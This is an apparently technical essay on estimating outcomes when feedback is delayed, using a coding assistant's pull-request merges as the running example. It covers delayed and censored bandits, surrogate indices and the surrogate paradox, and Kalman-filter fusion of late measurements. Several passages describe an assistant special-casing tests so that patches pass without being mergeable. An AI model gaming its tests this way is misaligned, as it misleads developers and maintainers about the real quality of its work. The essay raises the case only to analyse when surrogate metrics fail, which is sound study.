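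Suppose the assistant submits 1,200 minimal fixes, with a true merge rate of 45%, and then 1,200 rewrites, with a true merge rate of 30%. Each verdict arrives 280 submissions late on average, and the assistant credits it to the type of change it is submitting at the time. About 280 verdicts on minimal fixes arrive after the switch to rewrites, so the assistant counts $920 \times 0.45 = 414$ merges for minimal fixes, or 34.5%. For rewrites, it includes those late verdicts but not the roughly 280 still to come, and counts $280 \times 0.45 + 920 \times 0.30 = 402$ merges, or 33.5%. The estimated difference is therefore one percentage point, while the true difference is 15. If the assistant submitted ten times as many of each type before switching, the estimates would be about 44% and 30%.

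The algorithm therefore lengthens the stretches as it looks for smaller differences, and drops options that are clearly worse. If the learner knows only the mean delay, the worst-case regret from the delay exceeds Joulani and colleagues' bound for labelled feedback by a factor of $\log T$. The two match if the learner also knows an upper limit on the delay of at most roughly $\sqrt{T/K}$ rounds. In later stretches, the remaining options are almost equally good, so rewards arriving late from the previous stretch nearly make up for those that arrive after the current one ends. If the delay has no upper limit but the learner knows its variance, the regret includes an extra term proportional to that variance.

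These results describe how regret grows, but the regret itself can still be much larger than with labelled feedback. In simulations with two options that paid 0.5 and 0.6 on average, it settled at a constant multiple of the regret with labelled feedback. With exponential delays averaging 50 rounds, the version that used the variance had only just dropped the worse option after 250,000 rounds, which would take 34 years at 20 pull requests a day.

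### When silence looks like disapproval

People often report only one kind of outcome. A shopper who decides not to buy doesn't tell the advertiser, and a maintainer may leave an unwanted patch open indefinitely. Feedback that hasn't arrived yet is *censored*, and a learner may mistake it for a negative result. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) describes this ambiguity between outcomes that will never happen and outcomes that will happen later. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, the 6.9% of pull requests still open when data collection ended are censored.

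Suppose maintainers respond only when they approve, and the delays follow an exponential distribution. The assistant submits patches in two styles, A and B, and checks them after 5 days:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True approval rate | 30% | 20% |
| Mean delay of an approval | 10 days | 2 days |
| Approvals that arrive within 5 days | 39.3% | 91.8% |
| Approval rate if silence counts as rejection | 11.8% | 18.4% |

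The last row is the true rate multiplied by the share of approvals that have arrived, for example $0.30 \times (1 - e^{-5/10}) \approx 0.118$ for A. B seems almost 7 points better, although A is actually 10 points better. A larger sample of five-day-old patches wouldn't help, because the error is a bias. The apparent rates cross on about day 11. If the assistant submits both styles steadily and counts every patch, including today's, B seems better until about day 23.

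Leaving out the silent patches would be worse, because every remaining patch is an approval and both styles would score 100%.

Advertisers face this problem with *conversions*, actions such as a purchase after a click. *Display advertising* (2017) reports conversion delays ranging from a few milliseconds to months. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that about 59% of conversions in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo came on the first day, with the rest spread over a long period. Waiting 30 days for reliable labels makes the predictions badly out of date, but counting every click as a negative until a conversion arrives heavily biases them.

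### Correcting for approvals still to come

In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014), one model predicts whether a user will eventually convert and another predicts the delay. Let $p$ be the probability of eventual approval and $F(e)$ the share of approvals that arrive within $e$ days. Then

$$P(\text{silence after } e \text{ days}) = (1-p) + p\,\big(1-F(e)\big)$$

The first term covers patches that nobody will approve, and the second covers patches whose approval has not yet arrived. Dividing the second term by the sum of both gives the chance that a patch not yet approved will eventually be approved. After 5 days, this chance is 20.6% for A and 2.0% for B, so the learner should count an A patch that is not yet approved as about a fifth of an approval.

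That calculation needs $p$, which the learner is trying to estimate. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing outcomes and re-estimating the rates. If the learner knows the delay distribution and starts from A's apparent rate of 11.8%, its next three estimates are 18.4%, 22.4% and 25.0%, and later ones continue towards 30%. The paper uses these corrected counts in Thompson sampling, a bandit method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best.

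A simpler correction divides the apparent rate by the probability that an approval would have arrived by now. This gives $0.118/0.393 = 30\%$ for A and $0.184/0.918 = 20\%$ for B. When the learner knows the delay distribution and all the patches are the same age, both methods give the same answer. Chapelle's approach is more useful when the learner also has to estimate the delay.

Removing the bias increases the noise. With 100 patches in style A, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 17.5 percentage points after one day, 8.2 points after 5 days, and 4.6 points once all the approvals have arrived.

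### When the corrections fail

Both corrections need a good estimate of the delay distribution. Vernade and colleagues left that estimation to later work and assumed that the learner knew the distribution. If the assistant assumed a mean delay of 5 days for both styles, it would estimate 18.7% for A and 29.0% for B. The ranking would still be wrong, because dividing both rates by the same number cannot change their order.

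Recent data may not be enough to estimate the delay either. An approval rate of 20% with a mean delay of 5.6 days would also produce an apparent rate of 11.8% on day 5. After 2.5 days, the apparent rate would be 7.2%, compared with 6.6% for A, so telling the two explanations apart would take thousands of patches. Real delays can also change while the learner is estimating them. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that conversion delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard family of distributions and can change over time.

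Even if maintainers report both approvals and rejections, the delay may depend on the verdict. Suppose they approve half the patches, with approvals taking 10 days on average and rejections 2 days. After 5 days, 20% of all patches have an approval and 46% have a rejection, so only 30% of the verdicts received are approvals. Dividing the 20% by the overall share of verdicts received, 66%, gives the same 30%. To recover the true rate of 50%, the learner would have to divide by the share of approvals that have arrived, which requires knowing how delays differ between verdicts.

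Lancewicki and colleagues handle such cases without modelling the delay. Their algorithm widens its confidence intervals to cover the worst values the missing feedback could take, so it may have to wait until the missing share is small compared with the difference between the options. In the regret bound, the relevant quantile of the delay rises from, for example, the median to $1 - \Delta/4$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference from the best option. If that difference is 0.15 and delays are exponential with a mean of 14 days, the quantile rises from 10 days to 46.

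Schlisselberg and colleagues proved that dependence between delay and loss adds more regret when options share features, because the delay's contribution to regret then grows with $\sqrt{n}$. Dependence can also help when the delay is proportional to the loss, as when a network router tries to minimise travel time, because a long silence indicates a bad choice before the feedback arrives. For options without shared features, the regret added by delay can be as low as the mean delay of the best option.

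Waiting longer doesn't help with people who never answer. If maintainers would approve 30% of patches but report only 60% of their approvals, the learner will eventually see an approval rate of 18%. The data would look the same if the true rate were 18% and maintainers reported every approval. To distinguish the two cases, the assistant's developers would need other evidence, such as maintainers' verdicts on a random sample of the patches that got no response. Missing answers do less harm if people report rejections as well as approvals and are equally likely to report either. If a random quarter of them answer, Lancewicki and colleagues' bound is about four times as high as with complete feedback.

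### Delayed comparisons between two options

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. A bandit learner that receives such comparisons faces a *dueling bandit* problem. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with random delays. In each round, the learner picks the option it currently rates highest and a challenger that is promising or informative. The outcome of the comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model and counts only if it arrives within $M$ rounds, which happens with a known probability $\rho$.

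Their estimator replaces the result $y$, which is 1 if the first option wins and 0 if the second wins, with

$$\tilde y = \begin{cases} y/\rho & \text{if the comparison has arrived in time} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $\rho = 0.8$, each reported win for the first option counts as 1.25. A missing report counts as a win for the second option, and the extra weight on the first option's wins makes up for this on average. If the first option wins 60% of the time, the average label is $0.8 \times 0.6 \times 1.25 = 0.6$. The correction is incomplete for the latest $M$ rounds because some of their comparisons may still arrive.

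For options described by $n$ features, Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

$$\frac{M}{\rho\,\kappa}\; n\sqrt{T}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. A version that uses a neural network has a similar bound, with an effective dimension in place of $n$. The abstract gives the linear rate as $n\sqrt{T}$, but with a window of 280 rounds and $\rho = 0.8$ the omitted factor $M/\rho$ is 350. Delay thus multiplies the regret in this bound, whereas it only adds to the regret in Schlisselberg and colleagues' result for numerical rewards. This doesn't show that comparisons are inherently more costly to delay, since Wang and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound.

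Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with 20 options and on 29 tasks of choosing a prompt for a language model. Each task had 500 candidate prompts, and a prompt's reward was its accuracy on 50 validation examples. The new method had the lowest average regret on these tasks, beating both a learner that left out comparisons until their results arrived and one that filled in missing results with its own predictions. They attribute the second learner's poor results to prediction errors that reinforced themselves.

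Weighting's advantage over leaving out missing comparisons is harder to explain. In the paper's model, the delay doesn't depend on which option wins, so leaving out the missing comparisons reduces the amount of data without biasing it. For a single pair in which the first option wins 60% of the time and $\rho = 0.8$, the weighted estimate has a variance of $0.39/N$ after $N$ comparisons, compared with $0.30/N$ for the estimate from completed comparisons alone. Weighting therefore adds noise in this simple case, and the better results may come from another part of the algorithm.

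People might also take longer to compare two answers of similar quality. Suppose two options are equally good and only half of their comparisons arrive in time, but the learner still assumes $\rho = 0.8$. The average label is then $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.25 \approx 0.31$, so the second option seems clearly better. A learner that uses only completed comparisons would correctly estimate 0.5. The prompt experiments took their rewards from validation accuracy, so they provide no evidence on how human response times vary with difficulty.

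## Using fast signals to predict slow judgements

A learner can avoid much of the wait for a verdict by estimating it from a surrogate, a signal that arrives earlier. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of AIDS treatments, where doctors can measure the virus in a patient's blood well before they can compare death rates. For the coding assistant, test results are the obvious surrogate for the maintainers' verdicts.

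### Building a surrogate index

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, combine two datasets. The historical one records each case's background $X$, early signals $S$ and late outcome $Y$. The new experiment records the background, the action $A$ and the early signals, but the late outcome hasn't arrived yet. The *surrogate index* is the average late outcome in the historical data among cases with the same background and early signals:

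$$\tilde Y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{history}}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

The learner calculates this index for every case in the new experiment and compares its average between actions.

Suppose maintainers have merged half of the patches that passed the tests and none that failed. The index is then 0.5 for a patch that passes and 0 for one that fails. If a new version of the assistant raises the pass rate from 60% to 80%, the index predicts that the merge rate will rise from 30% to 40%. This prediction is available two weeks before the first verdict. The zero for failures is nearly realistic. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue.

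### What has to be true for the index to work

The experiment shows how an action changes the early signals, and the historical data show how early signals relate to late outcomes. Combining the two gives the action's effect on the late outcome under three assumptions:

| Assumption | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | $A \perp (Y(a), S(a)) \mid X$ | Among cases with the same background, the choice of action is unrelated to how the case would turn out under any action |
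| Surrogacy | $A \perp Y \mid S, X$ | For cases with the same background and early signals, the action gives no further information about the late outcome |
| Comparability | $Y$ given $S, X$ has the same distribution in both datasets | The link between early signals and late outcomes hasn't changed |

Here $Y(a)$ and $S(a)$ are the values that the outcome and the signals would take under action $a$.

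The effect of patch type would be confounded with bug difficulty if the assistant chose rewrites mainly for easy bugs. Suppose 80% of patches for easy bugs pass and 40% of patches for hard bugs pass, whether they are rewrites or minimal fixes. If easy bugs account for 80% of the rewrites and 20% of the minimal fixes, then 72% of rewrites and 48% of minimal fixes pass. The index then predicts merge rates of 36% for rewrites and 24% for minimal fixes, although the type of patch makes no difference. Choosing the type at random removes this error. So does comparing patches for equally hard bugs, as long as the developers have recorded the difficulty and each type has some chance of being tried on every kind of bug.

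Surrogacy fails if the assistant learns to special-case the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Suppose further training raises the pass rate from 60% to 90%, but all the extra passes come from special-casing, which the maintainers reject. The index predicts that the merge rate will rise from 30% to 45%, but it stays at 30%. A pass from the new version is less likely to lead to a merge than a pass from the old one, and the test result alone can't show this.

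Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. On the 95 issues that METR studied, Claude 4 Opus passed the tests 60 times and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 51 times. The maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude 4 Opus, because most of the gain came from patches that passed the tests but had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed only three more times than Claude 4 Opus, but its code quality was better. An index based on test results would have overrated the first upgrade and underrated the second.

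Surrogacy can also fail when the action affects the outcome only through the early signal. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example with a hidden trait $U$ that influences both:

$$S = T + U, \qquad Y = S + U$$

Here $T$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else. If nobody in the historical data received the treatment, then $S = U$ and $Y = 2S$, so the index predicts two units of the outcome for each unit of the early signal. The treatment raises $S$ by 1, so the index predicts an effect of 2, but the true effect is 1. Bibaut and colleagues consider this situation very common. On a streaming service, people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscription, so the correlation overstates the effect of extra viewing on retention. Clearly written bug reports could similarly inflate the correlation between patches passing the tests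 and satisfying the maintainers, because they make both easier.

Comparability fails if the maintainers change their standards. If many AI-written patches arrive and lead them to merge 40% of passing patches instead of 50%, a version with an 80% pass rate will have 32% of its patches merged, not the predicted 40%. Comparability also fails if the tests change, because a pass no longer means the same thing. The historical data must also include cases like the new ones, a condition that *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) calls surrogate support. If no past patch changed more than 500 lines, any prediction for a 2,000-line rewrite is extrapolation.

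### Getting the ranking right

Yang and colleagues show that an index is good enough for choosing between actions if it gets the sign of every difference between them right for each kind of case. Stricter maintainers won't necessarily change the ranking, since they may reduce the merge rates of both types of patch by the same proportion.

The earlier example with two types of patch fails even this weaker condition. Rewrites pass 80% of the time and minimal fixes 70%, but maintainers merge 30% of all rewrites and 45% of all minimal fixes. With equal numbers of each in the historical data, maintainers have again merged half of all passing patches, so the index predicts merge rates of 40% for rewrites and 35% for minimal fixes, which ranks them in the wrong order. Adding patch length to the early signals would correct the ranking if the maintainers object to length.

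Surrogacy generally becomes more plausible as the learner includes more signals. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) tests this on data from GAIN, a job-training programme, using people's employment status in each quarter after the training. A statistical test rejected surrogacy with two quarters of data but did not strongly reject it with six or more. The error in the estimated effects fell as the number of quarters rose from 2 to 12.

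### Correcting the index with the first verdicts

Once some verdicts have arrived, the developers can use them to check the index. Chen compares the index with *prediction-powered inference*, which measures the index's error on cases with known outcomes and subtracts it. If $\hat\tau$ is an estimated difference between two options, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau^{\,\text{verdicts}}_{\text{reviewed}} + \lambda\big(\hat\tau^{\,\text{index}}_{\text{all}} - \hat\tau^{\,\text{index}}_{\text{reviewed}}\big)$$

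Suppose rewrites score 12 points below minimal fixes in the first verdicts. On the index, rewrites score 7 points above minimal fixes for the same patches and 5 points above for all patches. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $-12 + (5 - 7) = -14$ points. The index's error in favour of rewrites is in both bracketed terms and cancels, leaving only a small adjustment for how the reviewed patches differ from the rest. A smaller $\lambda$ relies less on the index, which is better when the index's predictions are poor.

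In Chen's simulations, the index alone was much more precise when surrogacy held, but its confidence intervals often missed the true value when surrogacy failed. Chen also used data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding some of the purchases at random. The index's estimate was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the correct value only 7.2% of the time. A test for disagreement between the index and the corrected estimate detected the problem in 11% of trials. The test did detect the problem in Criteo's data on 14 million users. In simulations, however, larger samples also made smaller violations harmful, so there was always a range of harmful violations that usually went undetected.

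The correction also needs enough known outcomes, and the cases that have them must resemble the rest. The first verdicts to arrive on the coding assistant's patches are always for the oldest ones, so they can't correct the index for a version released last week.

### MetaBIO: waiting only for unfamiliar states

A bandit learner can use early signals while it is still choosing between options. In the model that Esposito and colleagues study, each action leads immediately to one of $S$ states, and a loss follows $d$ rounds later. The loss depends on the state but not on the action that led to it, so the model assumes surrogacy. For a pull request, the states might be a failed test, a pass with a short patch and a pass with a long one, and the loss might be 1 for a rejection and 0 for a merge.

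Their algorithm, MetaBIO, runs on top of an ordinary algorithm for delayed feedback. When the delay is fixed, it works as follows:

1. The ordinary algorithm chooses an action, and MetaBIO observes the resulting state.
2. If at least $d$ losses have already arrived for that state, MetaBIO immediately passes on their average in place of the actual loss.
3. Otherwise, it waits $d$ rounds for the actual loss, adds it to the state's record and passes on the updated average.

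One version subtracts a safety margin from the average, which shrinks as losses accumulate.

The learner waits at most about $2d$ times for each state, $d$ times while generating the losses it needs and up to $d$ more while the last of them arrive. With three states and 280 outstanding verdicts, the assistant waits for at most 1,680 verdicts, or 84 days' worth of submissions. After that, it gets a same-day estimate for every patch it submits.

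How much this helps depends on the link between states and losses. With $K$ actions and $T$ rounds, the best achievable regret is of the following order, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Link from states to losses | Regret |
|---|---|
| An adversary can change it | $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$ |
| Stable | $\sqrt{(K+\min\{S,d\})T}$ |

Intermediate observations help if the link is stable and there are fewer states than rounds of delay. With 10 actions, a delay of 1,000 rounds and 5 states, they reduce the rate by a factor of $\sqrt{1010/15} \approx 8.2$. If the link changes, the worst-case rate is the same as without them.

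The link between actions and states doesn't have to be stable, so the developers can update the assistant and still use the old averages, even if the update changes how often its patches reach each state. But if the maintainers become stricter, those averages are wrong for every version of the assistant.

The factor of 8 applies only in the long run. Any algorithm can also incur an unavoidable regret of about $(d+1)\sqrt{S}$, because it must wait for the first losses before it can estimate the loss associated with each state. In this example that regret is about 2,240, and the main term does not reach that size until about 334,000 rounds. At that point, if all the omitted constants were 1, intermediate observations would have reduced the regret by a factor of about 4.

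Too many states make the method useless or even harmful. In a simulation with 14 states and a delay of only 4 rounds, MetaBIO did worse than an algorithm that ignored the states. A variant called MetaAdaBIO avoids this by ignoring the states until the accumulated delay is large enough for them to help.

The need for few states conflicts with the need for detailed signals. Recording whether someone has a job each quarter gives 4 possible states after two quarters, 64 after six and 4,096 after twelve. With a delay of 280 rounds, using all twelve quarters would not improve the regret rate, even though surrogacy is most plausible with all twelve. A surrogate index can use such detailed data by fitting a formula that shares information between similar states, but the formula could be wrong.

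### When a good predictor ranks the options backwards

In the *surrogate paradox*, a signal predicts individual outcomes well but still ranks the worst option highest. In the example of the two types of patch, passing the tests and being merged have a correlation of about 0.45 across individual patches, but the type that passes more often is merged less often.

Bibaut and colleagues describe how this can happen on a subscription service. Suppose a change makes loyal users watch 10 more minutes a day, which doesn't affect whether they stay. It makes wavering users watch 2 fewer minutes, and 4% of them cancel as a result. If the two groups are equally large, average viewing rises by 4 minutes while retention falls by 2 percentage points.

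In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, produced the paradox in a simulation. They studied how to choose which notification to send to each user when a purchase or booking may come weeks later. Their simulated early signal was the true outcome plus noise and a bonus that depended on the option, with the largest bonus for the worst option. The signal had a correlation of +0.77 with the outcome across users, but the correlation between average signal and average outcome across options was −1.0. A policy that maximised the signal chose the worst option and did 50% worse than choosing at random and 67% worse than always choosing the best option. A policy would have the same losses if it always sent the worst of five messages with success rates of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

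When Lee and colleagues gave the largest bonus to the best option instead, the correlation across users was almost the same, at +0.80, but the policy chose correctly. The correlation across users therefore doesn't show whether a signal is useful or harmful, so they recommend checking the correlation across options before training on it.

This check can also miss damage. The researchers also used a public dataset of forest types, where the options were seven labels and the early signal was a classifier's confidence. They gave rare types increasing weight in training, a common way to handle unbalanced data. At a moderate weight, the policy was already 27% less accurate than always choosing the most common type, yet the correlation across options was still positive, at +0.21. It became clearly negative only at higher weights.

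In a live test with about five messages, a same-day signal predicted conversions across users, but its correlation with conversions across messages was about −0.8. Measuring the signal over a longer period made this correlation positive. Five messages are too few to establish such a correlation. In a later test with five new messages, the same-day signal would again have favoured messages that ranked in the middle or lower after 25 days, but the messages differed too little for that ranking to be reliable.

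### Why the density of a signal matters

Lee and colleagues found that a learner improves faster with the more frequent of two signals that both favour the right option. They simulated two rewards with the same best policy, one available after every event and the other after only 10% of events. Both rewards led to equally good policies when they trained on the whole record of events at once. But when they replayed the events one at a time, as a live system would experience them, the policy trained on the frequent reward was up to 50 percentage points ahead early on.

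The same thing happened in a simulation built with other researchers' software. After 18,000 rounds, learning from the frequent reward had closed about three-quarters of the gap between random choice and the best policy, while learning from the infrequent one had closed about two-fifths. Two signals can therefore look equal in a single comparison on past data even though a live system would learn much faster from one of them.

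Test results are a dense signal because every patch gets them within a minute. An early comment from a maintainer might predict the verdict better, but if only one patch in ten receives a comment, the assistant will learn from comments slowly. But a dense signal that ranks types of patch wrongly only makes the assistant settle on the wrong type sooner.

### How surrogates perform on online platforms

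In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared early predictions with later results in 200 tests at Netflix, which included 1,098 variants of its personalisation algorithms. They used an *autosurrogate*, a model that predicts a metric from its own early values. Theirs used a member's first 14 daily values to predict the daily average over 63 days.

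Of the variants the company would have launched based on the prediction, 79% would also have qualified on the 63-day results. The prediction identified 65% of all variants that qualified on those results. None of the variants it identified for launch were significantly harmful in the later data.

The two methods reportedly reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting no significant effect would have matched the 63-day results about 79% of the time. The 95% figure also seems slightly too high. The early predictions showed no significant effect about 86.5% of the time, compared with 79% for the 63-day results, so the two methods must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

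Zhang and colleagues argue that shorter tests are still worthwhile. With 65% recall, the company would need about 53% more tests to find as many good changes, but cutting each test from two months to two weeks could make room for up to four times as many tests. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

Yang and colleagues obtained similarly encouraging results with about 45,000 digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. The newspaper gave a randomly chosen group an eight-week discount, and the researchers used six months of revenue and reading habits to predict long-term outcomes. Using these predictions to choose who should get a discount worked about as well as using the actual long-term outcomes, and better than using short-term measures alone. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating for the Long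 Term* that the comparison could rule out large losses but had little power to detect smaller ones.

Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run, and that simple autosurrogates are hard to beat. They said reversals are more common with changes to content quality, pricing experiments, and games that charge players so aggressively that they leave.

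Several of the reported reversals involve quality. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Training a coding assistant on test results alone carries a similar risk.

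The Netflix results are probably a best case for the assistant's developers. The first 14 days made up 22% of the 63-day average, so the researchers had already observed part of what they were predicting. A merge happens only once, so there is no early part of it to observe, and the workshop's participants listed infrequent, one-time events among the cases where autosurrogates do poorly.

Participants also warned that a surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a company tries to raise it. If people who are active after 7 days are often still active after 60, a team might send everyone a notification on day 7. That would raise activity that day but might not raise it on day 60. Similarly, special-casing the tests makes code pass without making it more likely to be merged.

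### Methods that need weaker assumptions

A hidden common cause does less harm if the learner has results from many past experiments. In Chen's example, an experiment that raises the early signal by 1 also raises the late outcome by 1, so comparing average effects across experiments gives the correct ratio of 1, while comparing individuals gives 2. Bibaut and colleagues use this idea in their method, which treats past random assignments as *instruments*, meaning sources of variation in the early signal that are unrelated to the hidden trait. The basic version assumes that the effects of the early signal and the hidden trait on the outcome add together.

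Chance differences between groups can bring the error back. If the treated group happens to include more people with free time, both its early and late results will look better, even if the treatment does nothing. A simple regression across many small experiments would show the same misleading correlation. Bibaut and colleagues avoid this by splitting each experiment into two random halves, whose chance errors are independent, and multiplying the prediction error in one half by the prediction error in the other.

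*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) adjusts for the hidden cause using indirect measurements of it. The method needs one measurement that isn't affected by the action or the early signals, and another that is linked to the late outcome only through the early signals and the hidden cause. If the hidden cause is a bug's difficulty, the developers could use a difficulty rating from before the assistant starts and the number of attempts it makes before the tests pass. On data from Job Corps, a job-training programme, the method came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. But it still assumes that the action affects the outcome only through the early signals, so it wouldn't correct for special-casing.

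*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the surrogacy assumption by predicting a change's late effect directly from its early effects. The study used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. For each new experiment, the method finds past ones whose effects developed similarly between days 6 and 19, then fits a regression to predict the effect on day 55. An influence that bypasses the early signals doesn't harm the prediction if it was similar in the matched experiments.

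The DoorDash data gave Hartog and colleagues a reason to look for such a method. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relationships were linear, treatment effects should have followed the same trend as outcomes in the untreated groups, but a statistical test clearly rejected this ($p = 2.3 \times 10^{-5}$). The new method was more accurate than methods that predict each group's average outcome and then take the difference. They couldn't compare it with a standard surrogate index because they had no data on individual users.

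The method was trained on between 50 and 140 past experiments at a time. Few developers of a coding assistant are likely to have that many comparisons between versions with final verdicts. Even with enough comparisons, the method could fail the first time a version learned to special-case the tests. That version's early results would resemble those of past versions that had really improved, so the method would predict more merges. The developers would find the error only when maintainers reviewed some of the new version's patches.

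## Estimators that fuse measurements with unequal delays

Once maintainers' verdicts start to arrive, the coding assistant's developers have to combine them with the fast signals they already have. *Fusion* means combining several measurements into one estimate, weighting each by its reliability and the time it refers to.

### Weighting by precision

The *precision* of a measurement is 1 divided by its variance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate is the average weighted by precision, and the precisions add up. With a prior centred on zero with variance $v_0$, and measurements $z_i$ with variances $v_i$,

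$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i z_i/v_i}{1/v_0 + \sum_i 1/v_i}, \qquad \text{posterior variance} = \frac{1}{1/v_0 + \sum_i 1/v_i}$$

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 across versions of the assistant. An automated checker scores 100 patches from one version, and each score has a noise variance of 4. The scores also share an unknown bias with a variance of 0.25, perhaps because the checker gives higher scores to patches with long comments. Four maintainers each give an unbiased rating with a variance of 1.

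Averaging the 100 scores reduces their noise variance to 0.04 but leaves the bias as it was, so the average counts as one measurement with a variance of 0.29:

| Evidence | Total precision | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1 | 1 |
| Prior and 100 scores | 1 + 1/0.29 = 4.45 | 0.22 |
| Prior and unlimited scores | 1 + 1/0.25 = 5 | 0.20 |
| Prior, 100 scores and four ratings | 4.45 + 4 = 8.45 | 0.12 |

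More scores alone can never bring the variance below 0.20, but four ratings bring it to 0.12.

If the developers forget the bias, they will give the average score a precision of 25 and report a posterior variance of 0.04. The true error variance is 0.27, so their 95% intervals contain the right value only 54% of the time. When the ratings arrive, they help much less than they should, because the scores get 83% of the weight and the ratings 13%, when the correct weights are 41% and 47%. If the scores average 0.9 and the ratings 0.3, the estimate is 0.79 instead of 0.51.

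The developers can also compare the ratings with the scores to learn about the checker, which reduces the variance of its bias from 0.25 to 0.12. Suppose the next version's quality is unrelated to this one's, but the checker has the same bias. A hundred scores of the new version and no ratings would then give a posterior variance of 0.14 for its quality, compared with 0.22 if nobody had rated the old version. Ratings can therefore be useful even if they arrive after the developers have retired the version they refer to.

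### Tracking a quantity that changes

The *Kalman filter* extends precision weighting to a quantity that changes over time. It keeps an estimate $\hat x$ and its error variance $P$, and alternates between two steps. In the simplest case, the quantity changes at each step by a random amount with variance $q$, and a measurement $z$ has noise variance $r$:

$$\text{predict: } P \leftarrow P + q$$

$$\text{update: } K = \frac{P}{P+r}, \qquad \hat x \leftarrow \hat x + K(z - \hat x), \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)P$$

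The *gain* $K$ is the weight on the new measurement. In the predict step, the estimate stays the same but becomes less certain. The update step again weights the prediction and the measurement by their precisions, with the prediction as the prior.

A slow measurement $z^* = x_s + v^*$ is hard to fuse because it describes the state at an earlier time $s$ but arrives at time $k$. By then the filter has usually processed several fast measurements. There are three sound ways to include the late measurement.

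The most direct method is to re-run the filter. The learner stores its estimate from time $s$, updates it when $z^*$ arrives, and then reprocesses all the later measurements. This gives the best possible estimate but requires a lot of computation if the delay is long.

The learner can instead keep past states in the state vector, so that the filter estimates the present state and the last several together. A late measurement then refers to a state the filter is still estimating, so the ordinary update applies. This is also exact, but it needs much more memory. In *Optimal Update with Out-of-Sequence Measurements*, Zhang, Li and Zhu calculate that the storage grows with the square of the longest delay. A maximum delay of 280 steps requires about 78,400 covariance blocks. Their algorithm gives the same estimate with about 560, because it stores only what a late update will need.

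The third way, which Larsen, Andersen and colleagues (1998), in *Incorporation of Time Delayed Measurements in a Discrete-time Kalman Filter*, introduced, is to extrapolate the measurement to the present. The learner compares $z^*$ with its stored estimate from time $s$ and applies the difference to the current estimate, with a corrected gain:

$$\hat x_k \leftarrow \hat x_k + K^*(z^* - \hat x_s), \qquad K^* = M\,\frac{P_s}{P_s + r^*}, \qquad M = \prod_{i=s+1}^{k} (1-K_i)$$

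The factor $M$ is the share of an error in the old estimate that remains in the current one. Each fast measurement since time $s$ has removed part of that error, so the late measurement has less to correct.

### The cost of treating old evidence as current

Suppose maintainers rate version 1 of the assistant, whose quality has a prior variance of 1, and their average rating has a noise variance of 0.25. Before the ratings arrive, the developers release version 2, which changes the quality by a random amount with a variance of 1. They then measure version 2 with an unbiased test whose noise variance is 0.5. When the ratings finally arrive, there are several ways of using them to estimate the quality of version 2:

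| Treatment of the late ratings | True error variance | Variance the filter reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Re-run the filter, or keep the past state | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Extrapolate with the corrected gain | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Treat them as ratings of version 2 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Revise the estimate of version 1 and carry it forward | 0.94 | 1.18 |

Treating the ratings as current gives a worse estimate than discarding them, and the filter's reported error variance is about a quarter of the true value. It would have been exactly right if the update had not changed the quality. The harm depends on how much the assistant has changed since it produced the rated patches, not on how many days have passed.

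In the method behind the table's last row, the developers use the version 2 test to improve their estimate of version 1, add the ratings, and take the result as their prediction for version 2. Rotstein's *Optimal Filtering with Delayed and Non-Delayed Measurements* shows that this generally fails. Carrying the old estimate forward discards the test's information about how version 2 differs from version 1. Rotstein's alternative leaves the current estimate in place, compares the late measurement with the revised estimate of the past state, and sets the gain from the covariance between past and present errors. In this example, it matches the re-run filter. Rotstein notes that revising the past estimate usually adds little once a filter has settled, so the simpler extrapolation is often good enough.

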